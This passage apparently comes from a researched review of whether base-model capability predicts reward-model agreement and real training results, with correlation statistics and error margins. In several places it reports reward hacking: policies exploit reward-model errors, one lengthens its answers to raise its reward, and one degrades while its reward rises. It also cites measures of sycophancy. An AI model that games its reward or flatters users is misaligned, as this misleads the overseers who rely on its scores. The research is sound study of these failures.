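| MT-Bench | How highly an LLM judge rates the model's answers | 0.79 |
| ETHICS | Whether the model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Whether the model avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model avoids repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

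More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. If the distinction also holds for reward models, a more capable base model might recognise flattery more easily without giving it a lower score.

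The component was no better than training compute at predicting people's preferences. Compute correlated at 0.615 with Chatbot Arena and 0.80 with MT-Bench, almost the same as the component. The comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues had compute figures for only 21 of the 26 models, but it gives no reason to prefer a latent factor over a simple measure of scale for predicting preferences.

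Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, collected far more human ratings, but on only four models, the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 annotators compared the models' answers with GPT-3.5's in over 13,000 conversations. Most of the 160 benchmarks correlated strongly with these ratings. But ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest answers mostly fell as benchmark scores rose, and ratings for help with language and for open-ended questions had little correlation with most benchmarks.

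A comparison of four models from one family can't separate the effect of capability from that of size. Any two scores that rise steadily with size will correlate strongly, and with four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The three underlying dimensions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the correlations are also a consequence of the sample, since scores for four models can vary independently in at most three ways.

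Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from a regression fitted to the other three, and the predictions were mostly close. But each regression used about 150 benchmarks as predictors and only three models as data. Because the four models differ mainly in size, a linear fit on parameter count might have predicted the ratings just as well. They caution against reading too much into the result.

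### Matching judgements to factors

Researchers sometimes disagree about which kind of judgement a test measures. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) classes instruction following and RM-Bench's chat section as preference tasks, while Wang and colleagues class instruction following as objective and the chat section as adversarial. The classification matters for prediction because an average over all "preference" tasks would mostly reflect tests like RewardBench 2's Focus section, which tests whether a response stays on topic. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, five existing reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 46.8% to 85.3% on Focus, but only from 57.1% to 63.8% on Chatbot Arena votes.

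The table below therefore lists narrower kinds of judgement. The factors are only candidates, since none of these studies tested them on reward models.

| Judgement | Candidate factor | Direction of the evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a deliberate flaw | General factor | Improves with size and with more preference data | Moderate: several tests agree, but mostly within one model family |
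| Recognising a correct answer | General factor, plus knowledge, mathematics or coding | Usually improves with size, especially for hard questions | Moderate to strong: studies of LLM judges agree, though some mathematics tests show no gain |
| Applying a stated criterion | General factor | Improves with size | Moderate: a large effect in one model family, with criteria that reveal part of the answer |
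| Predicting votes between two sound responses | None established | Improves slightly with size, and more with suitable preference data | Moderate |
| Judging creative writing | None established | Little relationship across developers, some within them | Weak: few judges, and some doubtful scores |
| Judging safety | Knowledge, plus the policy learned in training | Positive for knowledge, no clear link for instruction following | Weak: ten judges |
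| Earning good ratings for its own answers | General factor or training compute | Positive overall, negative for some safety ratings | Moderate, but not a measure of judging |

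## Does agreement on a preference benchmark show that a reward model works in use?

Agreement on a preference benchmark predicts fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several answers, but it poorly predicts the quality of a language model trained with that reward model through reinforcement learning. Very low agreement does suggest that the trained model will be poor. A capability factor that predicts agreement therefore has the same limits.

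### Two uses, and how researchers test them

Researchers use the term "policy" for the language model whose answers a reward model scores. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Researchers test the reward model by grading only the answers it picks. They can reuse the same N answers for every reward model, so the test takes little compute.

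Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to increase

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Every reward model needs its own training run, so the studies below cover only 6 to 17 reward models each.

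Reinforcement learning can also amplify a reward model's flaws more than best-of-N selection does. In best-of-N selection, the reward model only scores answers from the original policy. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A flaw that affects 1% of answers at the start could affect most of them by the end of training, a problem known as reward hacking.

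### Checking a benchmark against people's votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark designed to predict how people would rate a policy after training. One part has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of answers. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and 32 answers to each from a single model, so a reward model has to distinguish that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

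An experiment tested which benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use by training copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer and a randomly chosen lower-scoring one formed a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

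The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Llama was rated 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because the model being trained can exploit a weakness in any category. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the ratings. For example, on hard prompts, a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as voters did (0.95) but picked the preferred answer in only 56.6% of pairs, and the model it trained was among the worst. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the project,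 Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using rank correlation for evaluating models and pairwise agreement for training them.

With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. That correlation is also among the highest of several dozen in the study, so it is probably an overestimate. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but the reward models were chosen from those that already did well on it. Their scores therefore varied too little to show that a high RewardBench score does harm.

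### Good at selecting, no better at training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses. For best-of-N selection, they used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 answers to each prompt, with prompts drawn from seven benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

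That result depends on the policy. The experiment used Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning because stronger models got too many of the 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. A developer with a strong policy should expect a weaker relationship, at least on tasks like these.

For reinforcement learning, the same starting policy was trained separately with each of 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The Tülu checkpoint trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model, averaged 60.3.

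| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu checkpoint as base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu checkpoint as base, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

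The nine matched reward models differ by almost 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The correlation between the two scores is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one with the highest produced a policy that scored 59.8. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across several training settings, which probably makes the policies' scores a little more similar.

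Across all 17 reward models the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.21 without the single worst one. The benchmark can evidently weed out a broken reward model. It can't rank decent ones, which is the choice a developer usually faces. (All nine matched models also started from just two Tülu checkpoints, so they mostly differ in training data and settings. They can't show whether a more capable base model would have trained a better policy.)

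Even a correlation of 0.87 does not guarantee that an individual choice will be good. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the most that someone could lose by trusting an evaluator with a given correlation. With 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 is compatible with the largest possible loss, because one badly misplaced model hardly affects a correlation over so many. This is the worst case, and the benchmark's top choice will usually be much better.

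### Why the reward model has to suit the policy

The three reward models in the last row of the table, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections from 16 answers. Yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Weakening the drift penalty didn't close the gap. Tülu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so a shared base model is evidently not enough to produce the larger gains.

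A likely reason is that a reward model has to judge the answers this particular policy writes, including unusual ones that appear as training changes the policy. A reward model that started from a close relative of the policy and learned from similar prompts may make fewer exploitable mistakes on those answers. Malik and colleagues show that the gap exists but not that this explains it, and the evidence on lineage comes from three reward models with the same base. Frick and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, in which InternLM2-7B-Reward raised Llama's rating by 26 points despite coming from a different model family. However, their DPO training used a fixed set of answers that Llama had already written, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

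Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a mathematical reason why the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. In a simplified model of training, the log-weight of an answer y changes at the rate

probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true values of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average value is −0.62. Each answer's growth rate is its probability times the amount by which its value exceeds that average, which gives 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the excellent answer and 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer grows so much faster that it crowds out the excellent one, and training can stall for a long time with the policy writing mostly mediocre answers.

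Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The excellent answer's rate rises to 0.020 and the mediocre one's falls to −0.004, so the policy moves directly toward the excellent answer. A benchmark would count this error against the reward model, even though the error helped. Errors about answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect, good or bad.

Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's agreement with preferences and the trained policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human preferences, both to measure agreement and to grade the trained policies, so disagreement between people can't explain the weak correlation. Ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below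 0.4, so the theory only partly explains why it is weak.

### Picking the right answer for the wrong reason

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which can also be checked. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B with an ordinary Qwen3-14B used as a judge. The two models' agreement scores were within a point of each other on all three benchmarks tested. When each model supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even though its reward kept rising.

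The models differed in the reasons they gave. On HelpSteer3, the reasons missed the decisive point in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a model might praise bullet points when the better response was the more sympathetic one. Lai and colleagues therefore defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. They tested whether this score or plain agreement better predicted the trained policy's average score on eight benchmarks.

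| Correlation with the trained policy's results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Preference Proxy Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all seven reward models | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity, all seven reward models | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The last two rows can be calculated from the scores Lai and colleagues publish for the other six reward models. Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, agreement predicts the results reasonably well, though fidelity still predicts them better on all three benchmarks. RRM-32B is a real failure that agreement didn't reveal, but seven reward models are too few to show how common such failures are.

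Gemini 3 Pro generated the reference reasons and also labeled whether other models' reasons matched them. On 53 cases checked by people, its labels were close to theirs (an F1 score of 0.90). The measure doesn't work for reward models that output only a number, because they give no reasons to compare.

Fidelity seems to follow capability more closely than agreement does. On HelpSteer3, the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct agreed with 72.8% of labels and GPT-5 with reasoning agreed with 76.0%, but their fidelity scores were 40.2% and 67.1%. Training also affects fidelity. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its agreement by 1.4 points but lowered its fidelity by 4.4 points.

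### When people want different things

A reward model that matches the majority's preferences may still serve an individual badly. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with criteria that mattered to the person asking. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters scored both kinds of response above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the responses written to meet them averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

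Without information about the user, the best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. With the criteria, it picked the right response in 98% to 99% of pairs. Larger models did not reliably do better, since InternLM2's reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than the one with 7 billion.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models that output a single number to steer a policy with half a billion parameters. Scores on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with results after PPO. Neither correlation is statistically significant, which would take about 0.89 with six models, though they describe the relationship as strong. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both uses. They also set β to zero, which removed the penalty for moving away from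 the starting policy, and two of the six trained policies performed worse than the starting policy.

### From a capability factor to a trained policy

Using a capability factor to predict a reward model's results in use depends on two imperfect correlations, one between the factor and agreement with human preferences, and one between agreement and results in use. Suppose the first is 0.8, about the level that Ahrabian and colleagues found for their better individual benchmarks. If the factor affects results in use only through agreement, its correlation with those results is 0.8 times the second correlation.

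For best-of-N selection, multiplying 0.8 by Malik and colleagues' 0.87 gives 0.70, so the factor would explain about 48% of the variation in results. For reinforcement learning, using Lai and colleagues' 0.37 instead gives 0.30, so the factor would explain about 9%. These figures come from different sets of models, so they only illustrate how quickly the prediction weakens.

The factor could also affect results by a route that agreement doesn't measure. If b is the correlation between agreement and results, the factor's own correlation with results can then lie anywhere within

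0.8b ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − b²))

The range is 0.40 to 0.99 for best-of-N selection and −0.26 to 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Capability may matter more for training than agreement scores imply. The fidelity scores suggest that more capable judges have better reasons even when their verdicts are hardly more accurate. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer length much more stable and did better on Arena-Hard. A developer would have to test the capability factor against trained policies to find out whether it matters more.

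## How precisely can a reward model's agreement be predicted?

If a capability factor correlated at 0.8 with reward models' agreement with human preferences, about as strongly as the better single benchmarks did in the 40-model study, its prediction for a new reward model would still be off by about 4 points on average. An error of that size is small enough to rule out poor base models but too large to choose among good ones, and most complications in real data make the prediction worse.

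### From a correlation to a margin of error

The correlation itself is uncertain, because 40 models are a small sample. Statisticians usually calculate its confidence interval with Fisher's transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With 40 models, the standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164, so the 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.164, or 0.78 to 1.42. This corresponds to correlations from 0.65 to 0.89.

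Even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.8, individual reward models' agreement would still differ from the prediction. The factor leaves 1 − r² of the variance in agreement unexplained, so the standard deviation of the prediction errors is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times that of agreement. Ahrabian and colleagues' 40 rating-based reward models have a mean agreement of 75.6% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the errors would have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 8.2 = 4.9 points.

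For a base model one standard deviation above average on the factor, the predicted agreement is 75.6 + 0.8 × 8.2 = 82.2%, with a 95% range of 82.2 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or 72.6% to 91.8%. That range includes 19 of the 21 reward models in the study whose base models have more than 6 billion parameters, so the prediction rules out few of them.

The error would be 6.2 points if the true correlation were 0.65 and 3.7 points if it were 0.89. Reducing it to 2 points would take a correlation of 0.97.

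A prediction of a reward model's agreement with human preferences should come with a range. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give each predicted benchmark score an 80% interval, whose width depends on their method's errors on other benchmarks. The intervals narrow as more models have scores on the benchmark. The same approach would suit reward models if enough of them shared a training method.

### Forty models, but far fewer independent ones

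Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent, but many of these 40 belong to the same few families. Related models share training data and methods, so if one scores above its prediction, the others probably will too. Open models are often related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found that 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture fall into only six unrelated groups.

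Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of models in a model's family, counting itself, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two related models. The 40 base models form about nine families, which gives an m of 6.35. If ρ is 0.3, the sample gives as much information as 40 / (1 + 5.35 × 0.3), or about 15, independent models. The formula is meant for averages, so it is only a rough guide for correlations. Nobody has measured ρ for reward models. With 15 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 widens to between 0.49 and 0.93.

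*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Across 19 models from eight developers, safety on one benchmark correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.88 for this correlation. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives a wider interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

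### A correlation that disappeared

The same audit shows that a small sample can mislead. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks itself. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

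The confidence interval for the correlation across seven models would have run from about −0.94 to 0.22, so the apparent trade-off was not statistically significant. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many studies of reward models in use have samples of about this size.

Another result from the audit is more relevant to reward models because it compares knowledge with judging. Among the first nine models, scores on the knowledge test MMLU correlated at 0.85 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, but among all 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. Here the interval for nine models, 0.43 to 0.97, excludes the later figure. The formula allows for chance variation in a random sample, but the first nine models were evidently not typical of the 20.

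The correlation also depended on how judging accuracy was measured. Across the same 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to judge better overall, mostly because they caught more of the unsafe records.

Wang, Han and colleagues also looked for latent factors but declined to infer a latent safety factor. Although the first principal component of three safety scores and two knowledge scores explained 48.7% of the variance, parallel analysis kept no factors when they repeated the analysis on ranks. Noisy scores are unlikely to explain the weak correlations, since each benchmark's model rankings stayed very consistent when the researchers resampled its questions.

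Two benchmarks can also correlate without testing the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.57 between a test of bias and a test of reasoning. But separate traits explain the answers to individual questions better than a single shared trait does.

### Why similar candidates are hard to separate

A correlation measured across a wide range of capability doesn't apply to a choice among similar base models. Let u be the spread of capability among the candidates, as a fraction of the spread in the original study. If the slope and the size of the errors stay the same, the correlation among the candidates is

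r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving the spread gives 0.4 / √(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.55. The errors are as large as before, but the differences the factor can predict are half as big.

The table shows what this means for a developer choosing among ten candidates. Its values are based on normal distributions, for which the chance of ranking two random candidates correctly is ½ + arcsin(r′)/π and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

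| Spread of capability | Correlation | Chance of ranking two candidates correctly | Average gain over a random pick | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 0.80 | 80% | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Half | 0.55 | 69% | 5 points | 4.0 points |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 60% | 2.5 points | 5.4 points |

Even among similar candidates, then, the factor is better than choosing at random, but the developer gives up more and more by trusting it.

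The 40-model study shows the same pattern with parameter count as the predictor. The correlation between log parameter count and agreement is 0.79 across all 40 rating-based reward models, but 0.40 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.74) among the 17 whose base models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. That interval includes the 0.1 that the formula predicts for such a narrow range of sizes, but also correlations high enough to be quite useful for prediction.

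Benchmarks are similarly poor predictors of one another among leading models. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, took recent models from a leaderboard dated 18 November 2026 and paired those in the upper half that ranked within three places of each other. They then predicted which model in each pair would score higher on a held-out benchmark. Predictions from four other benchmarks were right 68.6% of the time, and predictions from eight were right about 71% of the time. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.55 to 0.6 would give that accuracy. Agreement with human preferences is probably harder to predict, since it also depends on preference data and training.

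### Noisy labels and lucky predictors

Wrong or contested labels make reward models look more alike than they are. Suppose that a share e of the labels go against the majority's preference at random. A reward model that picks the majority's choice on a share a of pairs will then have a measured agreement of

e + (1 − 2e)a

If a quarter of the labels go against the majority, two reward models that match the majority on 90% and 80% of pairs will agree with 70% and 65% of the labels. This halves the gap between the models without halving the sampling error, which is about 2 points on a test with 500 pairs. A true standard deviation of 8.2 points across models would shrink to 4.1, so only 4.1² / (4.1² + 2²), or 81%, of the measured variance would be real. A correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.8 × √0.81 = 0.72.

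Noise of this kind hides a real relationship, so a weak correlation with people's votes doesn't prove that capability is irrelevant. But if the labels have a consistent bias, such as favouring one model family's style, collecting more pairs won't correct the ranking.

Choosing the best of many predictors has the opposite effect and makes the chosen one look better than it is. ANLI had the highest correlation of the 33 benchmarks that Ahrabian and colleagues compared, but its lead could be partly luck. If all 33 had a true correlation of 0.75 and their estimation errors were unrelated, the highest estimate from 40 independent models would average about 0.87. If the errors correlated at 0.7, which is more realistic because every benchmark is compared with the same 40 reward models, it would average about 0.82.

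*Submodular Benchmark Selection* shows that predictions can be much less accurate than the training data suggests. Alex Smola chose five benchmarks from a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with two thirds of the scores missing, and used them to predict the models' other scores. Based on correlations in the training data, the five should have explained 76% of the variance. On models left out of the training data, R² was −0.085, slightly worse than guessing the average every time. On a complete table of 5,452 models, the expected and actual values were almost identical (0.921 and 0.920).

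Choosing benchmark questions more carefully doesn't fully make up for having results from too few models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted benchmark scores from a small share of the questions, chosen to be informative without overlapping. The method outperformed competing methods when it had results from 30 or 50 earlier models, but performed poorly with very few.

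When Smola left out one whole family of models at a time, predictions of the missing family's benchmark scores were usually less accurate. Accuracy could drop more for reward models, because a family's data and training methods may affect how its models rate responses in ways that benchmark scores don't measure.

### One factor, or several?

A developer also has to decide how many factors to use. In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Louis Yiven Zhu compared two ways of deciding and got different answers. Zhu used the scores of 96 model configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings, on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that need several steps with tools.

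In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold derived from random data.

In the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11, once using the plain average of their scores and once using three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors in each training set so that the models being predicted could not influence them.

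| Predictor | Typical error, in standard deviations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale only | 0.74 | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.47 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.43 | 81% |

The three factors predicted better than the average did, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. It appeared only with linear regression methods. Methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, did better with the average.

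The two tests can give different results because, with only 96 models, a factor may be too small to pass parallel analysis and still slightly improve predictions. Failing parallel analysis therefore isn't enough reason to discard a second or third factor when predicting a reward model's agreement.

The gain is small in practice. If agreement were as predictable as these economic benchmarks, with a spread of 8.2 points, three factors would reduce the error from 3.9 to 3.5 points. That error would still be larger than many differences between good candidates.

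### Predicting beyond 10 billion parameters

The largest base model in the 40-model study has 10.3 billion parameters, and the newest dates from December 2024. Many of today's judges are far larger, so applying the study's results to them requires assuming that the same relationship holds.

Agreement in the study rises by about 5 points with each doubling of parameter count, but this straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely because it would reach 100% at roughly 100 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve, like the one Ruan and colleagues use, avoids predictions above 100%, but its upper end depends on the highest agreement that any reward model can reach. That maximum is hard to estimate from forty reward models that all score below 89%.

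The usual margin of error can understate the uncertainty for models far from the average, because it assumes a straight-line relationship and allows only for uncertainty about where the line lies. For a new model whose predictor value is d standard deviations from the average, the margin grows by a factor of about √(1 + 1/n + d²/(n − 1)), where n is the number of independent models used to fit the line. With 40 such models, the factor is only 1.12 at three standard deviations, which for parameter count means about 50 billion parameters.

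The relationship between capability and agreement shows signs of flattening. Cao and colleagues' judges stopped improving at around 30 billion parameters, and Malik and colleagues gained little from a 70-billion-parameter base model. The most capable current models can mostly be used only as prompted judges, because their developers don't release the weights outsiders would need to build a reward model. A line fitted to trained reward models may not describe these prompted judges at any size.

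Predictions are probably safer for models released only slightly later. Smola chose benchmarks using older models and tested those choices on models released later. On three collections of scores, the chosen benchmarks remained among the best available for predicting the newer models' other results. However, Smola used only one split by date for each collection and predicted benchmark scores, not how well models judge.

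### Which decisions a prediction can support

A developer usually wants to know which of two base models will make the better reward model. Each prediction has an error of 4.9 points, so the error in the predicted difference is √2 × 4.9 = 6.9 points if the two errors are independent. A model with a predicted lead of 2 points is then the better one only 61% of the time. For 95% confidence, the lead has to be about 11 points.

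Gaps that large are common between weak and strong base models, so a prediction is useful for discarding candidates. If the correlation is 0.8, a base model one standard deviation below average on the factor has about a 9% chance of making a better-than-average reward model and about a 0.1% chance of making one that is a standard deviation above average. If the correlation is 0.49, the bottom of the interval for 15 independent models, those chances rise to 29% and 4%. Discarding the model is still a reasonable risk at that correlation when training every candidate would be expensive.

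To pick the best of the remaining candidates, a developer has to train reward models from several of them and test each one. Agreement measured on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, a sixth of the prediction error. If the reward model is meant for reinforcement learning, the developer also has to test it there.
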